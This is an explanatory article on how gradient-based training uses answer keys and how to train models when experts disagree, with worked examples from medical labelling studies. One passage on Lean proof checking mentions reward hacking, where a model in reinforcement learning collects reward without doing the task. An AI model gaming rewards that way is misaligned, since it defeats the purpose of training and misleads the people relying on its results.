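# Training AI models on expert disagreement instead of ground truth

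## What does gradient-based training take from an answer key?

Training on expert disagreement means fitting a machine-learning model to the judgments of experts who contradict one another, usually because nobody has a settled answer. For example, two radiologists might read the same scan differently, or ten doctors might split six to four on which of two medical chatbot replies is safer. Developers then train the model on one expert's answer, the majority's answer, or the full distribution of votes.

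Nearly all current models learn by the same basic procedure. A training program compares the model's output with a reference answer and works out which small change to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them) would bring the two closer. It makes that change and moves on to the next example. Discussions of this procedure often confuse ground truth with the answer key. *Ground truth* is the fact that a label should record, if there is one, such as whether a patient has a tumour. The training program has access only to the *answer key*, which is the set of reference answers used in training, correct or not, such as the diagnosis in the patient's file.

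### One label and its gradient

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a model that sorts photographs into cat, chicken and dog. For one photograph the model computes a raw score for each answer: 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Practitioners call these scores logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. With z for the scores and p for the probabilities:

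p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The exponentials here are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Each time a language model produces a token (a word or word fragment), it does the same calculation over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

The key supplies a *hard label*, a single answer that serves as the target for the example. In vector form it has a 1 in the place of the labelled answer and a 0 everywhere else, so "chicken" becomes y = (0, 1, 0). This is a one-hot vector. The *loss* measures the gap between output and target in one number. For classifiers and language models it is normally the cross-entropy, which for a hard label reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer:

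L = −Σ_j y_j log p_j = −log p_label

The loss is 0.37 if the label is "chicken" and 2.27 if it is "dog". The loss uses a logarithm because it changes smoothly with the parameters. A count of mistakes has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, since a tiny change in the parameters almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it gives the training procedure no direction to move in.

The *gradient* is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Its form on the scores takes two lines to derive. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

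L = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_label

Now differentiate with respect to one score z_j. The first term yields exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_j again. The second yields 1 if j is the labelled answer and 0 if it is not, which is y_j. So

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − y_j

The gradient on the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) start from this expression in *Same Target, Different Basins*, then replace the single label with a distribution of annotators' votes.

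In the table below, only the label changes, while the photograph and the model stay the same. The last column shows the probabilities after one step that subtracts the gradient from the scores. Real training takes far smaller steps and updates the parameters, which changes the scores indirectly.

| Label in the key | Loss | Gradient (cat, chicken, dog) | Probabilities after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
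| cat | 1.57 | (−0.79, 0.69, 0.10) | (0.51, 0.39, 0.10) |
| chicken | 0.37 | (0.21, −0.31, 0.10) | (0.14, 0.78, 0.08) |
| dog | 2.27 | (0.21, 0.69, −0.90) | (0.22, 0.45, 0.33) |

Suppose the photograph shows a chicken but an annotator mistakenly typed "dog". The program performs the same subtraction as before, and one step more than triples the probability of the false answer. The gradient is about three times as long as it would have been with the correct label, because the model had given "dog" so little probability. A model that is already mostly right therefore takes larger steps on wrong labels than on correct ones.

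To calculate the gradient for the parameters, the program multiplies p − y by a table of how much each score depends on each parameter. The label appears in this calculation only as y, and the formula has no term for who supplied it, how sure they were, or whether a colleague would have chosen a different label.

### Rewards in place of labels

Much of the recent progress in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning. The model generates its own responses instead of learning from written target responses, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes by checking the response against a known answer, a set of software tests or a proof checker. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, credit such rewards with recent breakthroughs in reasoning. They also see a limit to this approach, because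 human labelling is expensive and reliable answers get harder to find as models approach or pass specialists in a field.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm on which a good deal of this work relies, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For one question, the current model generates a group of responses, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath runs. A reward function scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward r_i and divides by the group's standard deviation:

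A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, A_i, is the response's advantage. Training makes tokens more likely if they are in responses that scored above the group's average and less likely if they are in responses that scored below it, within limits that keep any one update from changing the model too much.

Suppose four responses to an arithmetic question end in 12, 12, 12 and 15, and the reward is 1 for a match with the key and 0 otherwise. If the key is 15, the average reward is 0.25, the 15 has an advantage of +1.73 and each 12 has −0.58. If the key is 12, the same algorithm applied to the same responses flips every sign, giving each 12 an advantage of +0.58 and the 15 an advantage of −1.73.

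This is close kin to the hard-label case. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the change in the scores after the model samples one answer as

change in z = step size × A × (one-hot vector of the sampled answer − p)

With A equal to 1, that is the same step that a hard label would have produced. So a response with a positive advantage acts as a label that the model wrote for itself, weighted according to the reward, while a negative advantage pushes the model away from the response. *DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with one general formula, in which they differ in the source of the text and in a single multiplier. The multiplier is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning, which imitates responses that people selected, and depends on the reward for GRPO. The paper adds that all these methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, although nobody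 can guarantee that it is reliable.

The one real difference is that a question contributes nothing to the update when no response matches the key. If the key in the arithmetic example is 20, all four rewards are zero, so each equals the average. A question also contributes nothing when every response is right. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement-learning system for mathematics, treats this as a practical problem. As the model improves, more questions reach a perfect score and stop contributing to the gradient, so each batch provides less training signal. The system therefore discards questions on which the responses are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding that step raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

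Groups that produce no gradient are common. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, sampled 16 responses to each of 256 questions from a small open model, and only 164 of the groups contained both right and wrong answers. A wrong entry in the key therefore does damage less reliably under GRPO than in supervised training. A false reference answer has no effect there until a response matches it, whereas a supervised label of "dog" pushes the model toward "dog" even if the model would never have said it. GRPO also works the same way wherever the target comes from. Wilson and colleagues ran it both with reference answers and with the model's own most frequent answer, and changed nothing but the target.

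### What stands behind a key

Papers in this field tend to use "ground truth" for whatever the reward function compares a model's answer with, and *DAPO* does the same. Its team gathered competition problems from the web, partly by scraping and partly by hand. Fractions and roots are awkward to compare automatically, so the team had a language model rewrite questions with such answers to make every answer a whole number. The answers that *DAPO* calls ground truth could therefore contain errors from a website, an annotator or the language model.

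One can rank answer keys by what could expose a wrong entry without asking for another person's opinion. Proof checkers and program tests rank highest, followed by recorded outcomes, reference answers worked out in advance, *consensus labels* (hard labels made from several experts' labels by majority vote or discussion), and finally the opinion of one expert. The ranking is a poor guide to error rates, since a careful specialist can easily make fewer errors than a sloppy set of tests.

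Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, is about as strong as an answer key gets, because a small, trusted core program checks every step. But Lean only checks the proof of the statement it receives, and somebody has to translate the original theorem into that statement. *AIProver* (2026), on automatic translation of research mathematics into Lean, uses a separate judge to decide whether the formal version states the same theorem, with no assumptions added and no conditions dropped. Lean can also accept a useless answer when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. For example, a model asked for all the numbers that solve an equation can reply "the set of numbers that solve it" and prove that this is correct. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) notes that Lean does not check whether anyone derived the answer,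 and that in reinforcement learning this loophole leads to reward hacking, where the model collects reward without doing the task.

Software tests are weaker, because a test covers only the behaviour its writer thought of. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks with hidden tests. An automated review, checked by humans, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests rejected working code because they required implementation details that the task never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. Used as training rewards, such tests would push a model away from good solutions or towards bad ones.

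A recorded outcome is something that happened, such as a borrower repaying a loan, a biopsy finding cancer, or a river flooding. Whether it happened isn't a matter of judgment, but someone's judgment often determines which outcomes are recorded. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it chose to lend to them.

Reference answers depend on whoever worked them out, which is a serious limitation at the edge of a field. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of very hard questions across many subjects. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not establish whether the remaining 689 were valid. Repairs ranged from clearer wording to new answers, so these figures do not give a rate of false answers. On the items whose question or answer had been wrong, the accuracy of eight leading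 models rose by 30 to 40 points after the correction. Some of that gain presumably came from answers that were marked wrong under the old key.

Errors in answer keys can also be systematic. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found many answer keys that treat depreciation or percentage growth at a "constant rate" as linear, when it is exponential. In training, every question with this error would push the model toward the same misunderstanding. Like the other audits, this one covers tests for finished models. A training reward also compares the model's answers with an answer key, and that key has probably been checked less, since few people publish corrections to training data.

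Several experts together catch errors that one would miss, but they don't catch everything. For SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 problems that a strong model kept failing. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit targeted problems that were likely to be faulty, so the share across all 500 must be lower, but three reviewers per problem had still missed dozens of faults.

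*DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. This is a rough estimate, since the paper's source is a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. It is still concerning, because a patient annotator can work out whether a step in a school-level or competition-level solution is right, while many of the questions that developers put to doctors, lawyers or ethicists have no definite answer that an annotator could work out.

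### The key in unlabelled text

Language models get most of their training from text that nobody has labelled. It would be easy to conclude that this stage, pretraining, runs without a key. In fact the text is the key. The model reads the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token, and the target is the token that actually follows. *PretrainRL* (2026) writes the loss for a passage x as

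L = −Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

averaged over the whole collection of text. Each term is the cross-entropy from the photograph example, with the vocabulary in place of the three animals, so the gradient on the scores is again p − y.

He and colleagues describe such text as holding "latent ground truth" that does not depend on the model's own output. But the text is ground truth only about what its author wrote. If a web page wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is still the correct next word for that page, and training on it makes the model more likely to predict "Sydney".

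In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The study measured the share of probability that a model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, reached 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size, with shares between 43.5% and 48.8%. (The shortfall below 50% comes mostly from the false solutions being slightly shorter.) One false rule of a different design did lose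 to the truth, by 55.6% to 44.4%, so consistency alone does not determine the outcome. The models were tiny and the data artificial, but the experiment isolates the effect of the loss, which by itself gave only a modest preference for correct answers, and sometimes none.

Large models trained on natural text have a messier version of the same problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that where a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure in pretraining will make it produce some falsehoods. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether a model follows what is true or what sounds true. They gave it correctly marked examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer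 than its year. Across successive snapshots of the same training run, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true. The pretraining loss looked stable throughout, so a steadily good fit to the answer key was compatible with either behavior.

An expert's label, like a sentence on a web page, reliably records what its author said, but it records the truth only as far as the author was right. Where a proof, a test or an outcome exists, somebody can eventually find the errors and correct the key. Many of the fields where people now want to use AI have no such check, and their experts contradict one another. The gradient p − y still needs a value for y, and in those fields the value can only come from what the experts say.

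## How often do experts disagree, and why?

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is raw agreement, the share of cases to which they give the same label. It misleads when one answer is far more common than the other. Suppose two radiologists, A and B, each read the same 100 scans and mark every scan "tumour" or "clear":

| | B: tumour | B: clear |
|---|---|---|
| A: tumour | 1 | 5 |
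| A: clear | 5 | 89 |

They agree on 90 scans out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them marked only 6 scans as tumours, and two people who handed out 6 tumour labels at random would usually agree too. Both would say "clear" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the scans and "tumour" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, so they would match on 88.72% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is

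κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.9000 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The radiologists' kappa is close to 0 because they agreed on only one of the 11 scans in which at least one of them suspected a tumour. If they had agreed on 45 tumours and 45 clear scans, the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

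Real data can be just as lopsided. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators check each section of chatbot answers to medical questions for factual errors. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa and works with many raters who each label only some of the cases, was only about 0.15. Both annotators found no error in 10,859 pairings, and both found one in only 313. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022) describes a similar pattern in diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Three specialists agreed completely on 110 patients, 98% of whom had no disease. They agreed on only two of the 36 patients with more than mild disease.

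The threshold for an acceptable kappa is a convention, and specialists have lowered it. In the 1970s psychiatric researchers called only values above 0.7 satisfactory, while researchers in a major set of trials in 2013 called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". A high kappa also doesn't show that anyone is right, since two doctors who share a mistaken habit can score a perfect 1.

### Doctors, pathologists and psychiatrists

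HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well chatbots handle medical conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. A case consists of a conversation, a chatbot's response and one criterion, such as whether the response told the user to seek emergency care. Each physician marked the criterion as met or not met. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

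Borgohain and Mariathas cite evidence that practising US pathologists matched an expert panel's diagnosis on 75.3% of their breast pathology readings. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

Agreement varies more in psychiatry. For *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) had two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression. It also varied by hospital; for bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at a site in San Antonio. Agreement is generally higher with scripted interviews. For *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for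 Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026) pooled 46 studies of such interviews and found a kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders and 0.72 for substance use disorders.

Some of this disagreement may arise because a patient tells two interviewers different things. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) removed this source of disagreement by giving identical written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Two doctors reading the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, against 13% expected by chance (alpha = 0.48). Doctors with fifteen or more years of experience agreed with one another no better than beginners did.

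The researchers wrote one case to depict schizophrenia, but 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors focused on the prominent obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones, which take precedence under the diagnostic rules. If the researchers' reference diagnosis is right, these are *shared errors*, mistakes that many experts make in the same direction. Using the most common answer would then put the wrong diagnosis in the answer key, and polling another thousand doctors would probably not change that. *Independent errors*, which differ from expert to expert, would tend to cancel out in a large enough vote.

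### Where the variation lies in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas scored each label as 1 for met and 0 for not met. They then fitted a statistical model that treats a label as an overall average plus an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion and a leftover, the residual:

| Source of variation in the labels | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
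| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The identity of the physician explains very little of the variation in grades, so doctors don't differ much in overall strictness. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explains more of the variation in grades because chatbots meet some criteria more easily than others. But the criteria that are hard to meet are not especially contentious, and the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

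The 82% residual includes more than disagreement between doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it as the sum of case-specific judgment, as when a doctor who is lenient in general objects to one particular phrase, and chance, since the same doctor might grade the same case differently on another day. However, their model has no separate term for the case, so a poor response that both doctors failed also adds to the residual. Two doctors disagree on about 22% of cases, and for yes-or-no labels the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, while the residual is 0.148. By this rough calculation, more than a quarter of the residual must come from differences between responses on which the doctors agreed, and disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in the labels.

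Almost nothing predicts which cases doctors will disagree on. In 300 pairwise comparisons of medical specialties, no pair differed reliably. A predictor trained on numerical summaries of each case's full text did no better than chance at telling disputed cases from undisputed ones.

Missing information was one of the few things that affected how often graders disagreed. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations, covering 8,526 cases, by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders disagreed 13.2% of the time when the physicians saw no uncertainty, and 28.0% of the time when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, an odds ratio of about 2.55. When the only uncertainty was medical, meaning the science gives no clear answer, graders disagreed 13.4% of the time. The odds ratio compared with no uncertainty was 1.01, with a confidence interval of 0.82 to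 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Although the effect of missing context is clear, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The dataset has two limitations that more analysis cannot fix. First, 94.1% of cases have exactly two graders, so nearly every dispute is one grader against another, which cannot show whether the profession is evenly split or one grader holds an unusual view. Second, no physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate case-specific judgment from chance. Chance may well account for much of the disagreement. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that when pathologists re-read breast biopsies they had diagnosed earlier, they repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases.

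### Five causes of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement in language tasks, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. Someone building an answer key also needs to know whether the experts would agree if they had more information and time, because that determines whether there is a single right label to look for.

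Some experts disagree only because one of them has made a slip. An expert who overlooks a tiny haemorrhage in a photograph, for example, will usually accept the correction once a colleague points to it. Slips are common. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. But when everyone makes the same slip, they agree, so nobody looks for it. Cecil and Freedman had a language model search the same chatbot answers for errors, and it flagged 389 sections in which the human annotators had reported none. They sent these to medical experts and fact-checkers along with 445 other sections, most of which the annotators had disputed. The reviewers judged that most of the 834 sections contained an error.

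Supplying missing information can also resolve disagreement, at least in principle. Two doctors may grade a chatbot's reply about a child's fever differently because one pictures a newborn and the other a ten-year-old, and telling them the age may settle the dispute. But users of the model trained on their labels may never mention the age. It is then more useful to ask the doctors how a chatbot should reply without knowing the age, and they could disagree about that too.

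Sometimes experts see the same thing but apply different rules. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to look for signs of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre instead of the one specified in the protocol (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye). The specialists converged as soon as they settled on a rule. That rule was partly a matter of choice, since the same research team used two disc diameters for the images used to tune its model and one for those used to test it.

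Differences in values or risk tolerance can survive full agreement on the facts. Let p be the probability that a patient's chest pain is an emergency, M the harm of missing one and F the harm of a needless trip to hospital. A doctor who wants to minimise expected harm sends the patient in when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

A doctor who considers a missed emergency 99 times as bad as a needless trip to the emergency room sends anyone whose risk is above 1%. A colleague who puts the ratio at 19 sends only patients whose risk is above 5%. If both estimate a patient's risk at 2%, they give opposite labels, and they would still disagree if a more precise estimate put it at 2.1%. Further tests would make them agree only if the estimate fell below 1% or rose above 5%. HealthBench lists risk tolerance among the likely sources of disagreement, but the data do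 not show how much it contributes.

Finally, experts may disagree because there is no settled fact to agree on. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example of a person who is asked whether everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." An annotator could defend labeling the reply as either yes or no. Plank reserves the word "error" for things like lapses of attention and calls defensible differences "human label variation", because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold. Diagnosing atypia raises a similar problem, since breast tissue varies continuously from harmless to malignant and the boundaries between the diagnoses are partly conventional. More information would not make a panel agree on such questions, though the panel could adopt a convention. Even the best-informed panel might also split on an open scientific question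 today, but a future trial might answer it.

That last case may explain the surprising odds ratio of 1.01 in HealthBench. The graders judged whether a response met a criterion, not which treatment works. Doctors who don't know which treatment is better can still agree that a chatbot should admit the evidence is unclear. A developer can therefore reword a question that experts can't answer into one they can.

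### What discussion changes

Majority voting treats these five causes alike. *Adjudication* tries to do better by having experts review the disputed cases and decide on a final label, usually through discussion. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the three retina specialists first graded 1,813 photographs independently on a five-step scale of retinopathy. They then discussed every image on which they had differed, partly online and partly in live sessions, until they agreed. The table compares the majority of their first grades with the result:

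| Grade after discussion | Images | Majority had the same grade | Majority was lower | Majority was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |

Discussion changed 113 grades (6%), 97 of them to a more severe grade. Of the eyes that the panel later graded as mild disease, the majority had graded almost half as healthy. It had also missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Even so, the weighted kappa (a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones) between the majority grades and the final grades was 0.91, because most of the eyes were plainly healthy.

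Krause and colleagues also compared the panel's final grades with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists to find out what goes wrong in a vote. In 36% of the 193 differences, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that can show up as a few red pixels. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion. Dust stays in place from one photograph to the next, so graders can make the same mistake repeatedly.

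The choice of grades also affected what the researchers could learn about their model. When they gave it sharper images, its measured ability to detect mild or worse disease barely improved against the majority grades, but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sharper images probably revealed small lesions that the majority had missed, so correct detections counted as false alarms under the majority grades. Because adjudicating everything would have cost too much, the team adjudicated a set equal to about 0.22% of the training images, used it to choose the model's settings, and left the labels in the main training set as they were.

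In the breast biopsy study, two of the three pathologists on the expert panel initially missed a tiny spot of invasive cancer on one slide. They accepted the finding when the panel met, but a majority vote of their initial readings would have recorded the woman's cancer as non-invasive.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) gives more recent figures from outside medicine. Three people read 651 short descriptions of charitable grants to US universities and decided whether each grant was for research. They split two to one on 152 descriptions and then discussed them. Discussion overturned the majority vote on 53 of these, about a third, with 46 reversals in one direction and 7 in the other. Under the agreed labels, research grants totaled $13.49 billion over five years, $2.20 billion more than under the first reader's labels alone.

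It is harder to say how many of those 53 reversals were improvements. The readers could see one another's original labels during the discussion, and the final label matched one reader on 109 of the disputed texts and another on only 57. The first reader may have understood the instructions better, or may simply have argued harder. The retinopathy study has a related weakness, because it judged the specialists' first grades against final grades set by those same specialists. Nobody checked the results against a later examination or an independent panel.

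Discussion works best when one expert has evidence that the others can check, such as a red dot, a forgotten line in the patient's notes or the wording of a rule. Discussion can also clarify the task. The retina specialists resolved many of their differences by agreeing on more precise boundaries between grades, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than is usual in everyday practice.

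A panel may agree because its members defer to a senior colleague or get tired of arguing. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025), a senior specialist settled disputes between pairs of trainee graders every week. After eight meetings, their agreement on severity had reached a kappa of about 0.9. The trainees may have become more accurate, or they may have learned to grade as the specialist did, and kappa would rise either way. An outside panel could help distinguish these explanations, but only if its members agree with each other. When Cecil and Freedman gave the same disputed sections to two medical experts working separately, the experts contradicted each other on 19% of them. Pairs of fact-checkers did so on 33%.

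Conformity damages an answer key most when experts differ over values or conventions. Ten doctors who split six to four over whether to send a patient to hospital might settle on "send" after an hour's discussion without any of them changing their view of the risk. The key then records only "send", just as it would if all ten had agreed from the start.

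## What does a model learn when every expert's label is kept?

Suppose ten doctors read a patient's message and choose what a chatbot should advise. Six choose "go to hospital today", three choose "see your GP this week" and one chooses "stay at home". A majority vote keeps "go to hospital today" as the correct answer and discards the other four votes. To keep every vote, a developer can store ten training examples, each pairing the message with one doctor's answer, or a single example whose target is a *soft label*, a probability distribution over the answers. Here the soft label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

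A model trained on every expert's label learns to output a summary of the experts' answers, and the loss determines which summary. Contradictory labels still teach the model, because their effects cancel out only once its output matches that summary.

### What each loss converges to

The cleanest results assume unlimited data, with any number of experts labelling each case, and a model flexible enough to give each case whichever output has the lowest average loss. Let p_k be the share of experts who choose answer k, and q_k the probability that the model gives to it. (The photograph example used p for the model's probabilities, but research on disagreement usually reserves p for the people.) The average cross-entropy over all the experts' labels is −Σ_k p_k log q_k. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use a standard identity to split it into two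 parts:

−Σ_k p_k log q_k = −Σ_k p_k log p_k + Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The first part is the entropy of the experts' answers, which measures how divided they are. Training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is never negative. Since log x is at most x − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ p_k log(q_k / p_k), is at most Σ (q_k − p_k), which is zero. It equals zero only when q_k = p_k for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the experts' split.

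For the ten doctors, the lowest possible average loss is 0.90. A model that gave 98% to "hospital" and 1% to each alternative would have an average loss of 1.85, because the loss on each of the four dissenting labels would be 4.6.

The reverse divergence, with p and q swapped, is also zero when q equals p. Singh and colleagues mistakenly say that it would be lowest at (1, 0, 0) for this same 6/3/1 split, where it is actually 0.51. The direction matters only if the model is too limited to reproduce the split. The forward version then penalises the model heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer that some experts chose, while the reverse version lets it concentrate on one answer.

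Other losses teach the model other summaries of the labels. Suppose five doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack as 1%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 40%, and the model outputs a single number m. With squared error, the average loss is the mean of (y − m)², where y is a doctor's estimate. Its slope is 2 × (m − the mean of y), which is zero when m is the mean, 10%. With absolute error, raising m slightly reduces the loss for each estimate above it and increases the loss by the same amount for each estimate below it, however far away they are. The loss is therefore lowest when as many estimates lie above m as below it, which happens at the median, 3%.

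| Training data and loss | Output converges to | For the five doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, cross-entropy | The distribution of answers | 40% on "1%", and 20% each on "3%", "5%" and "40%" |
| Every estimate, squared error | The mean | 10% |
| Every estimate, absolute error | The median | 3% |
| Most common answer only, cross-entropy | The most common answer | 100% on "1%" |

The one alarmed doctor raises the mean from 2.5% to 10%, but the median only from 2% to 3%.

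Whether a model trained on every expert's label learns their disagreement depends partly on the loss function. Suppose 60% of experts answer yes to a yes-or-no question, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. The average absolute error for an output q between 0 and 1 is 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q, or 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1. A model trained to minimize it would give the same output as if every expert had answered yes. Squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest at q = 0.6, the share of experts who answered yes.

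The last row of the table assumes the key contains the most common answer among all experts, but real panels are small. If 60% of doctors would answer yes, a panel of three has a yes majority 65% of the time, a panel of nine 73%, and a panel of 101 about 98%. A model trained on majority labels converges to these figures, so a larger panel makes it more overconfident about what any one doctor would answer.

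*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a simple statistical model in which every labeller applies the same underlying rule with random errors. Training on all the labels recovers the correct probabilities, while training on the majority vote of m labellers inflates the model's scores by a factor that grows like √m. Majority votes also give a less precise estimate of the boundary between yes and no, because its variance shrinks in proportion to only 1/√m, compared with 1/m when all the labels are used. These advantages of keeping every label depend on modelling correctly how people label. If that model is wrong, extra labellers eventually stop improving the boundary learned from all the labels but continue to improve the one learned from majority votes.

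Real models also see most cases only once, and they treat similar cases alike. Suppose doctors unanimously choose "hospital" for one group of patients and "stay at home" for an equally large group, and the model cannot distinguish the groups. It will converge to 50% for each answer, although the doctors agreed on every patient. An output of 60% may therefore mean that doctors disagree, or that the model has missed something every doctor would notice.

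### One expert's label at a time

A developer does not need to put the whole distribution into the loss. The program can pick one of the ten doctors at random each time the message comes up and train on that doctor's answer as an ordinary hard label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that this has the same average effect. With e_y for the one-hot vector of the sampled answer, the gradient on the scores is q − e_y. The program draws each answer with probability p_k, so the average of e_y is p, and

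average of (q − e_y) = q − p

That is also the gradient of the soft-label loss. If the model starts by giving each of the three answers a probability of one third, the average gradient is (−0.27, 0.03, 0.23). Training steps the opposite way, so on average the first step raises "hospital", slightly lowers "GP" and lowers "stay at home" more. The average pull disappears when q reaches (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the individual updates do not:

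| Sampled label | How often | Gradient when q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 60% | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.26 |
| GP | 30% | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) | 0.86 |
| Stay at home | 10% | (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) | 1.26 |
| Weighted average | | (0, 0, 0) | 0.54 |

The 0.54 is the variance that sampling adds, and it follows directly from the split. For each answer, the one-hot entry is 1 with probability p_k and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_k(1 − p_k). Adding these up gives

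1 − Σ_k p_k² = 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54

The measure of annotator disagreement would be 0 for a unanimous panel and 0.67 for an even three-way split. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments, the variance of gradients in the network's last layer closely followed this disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

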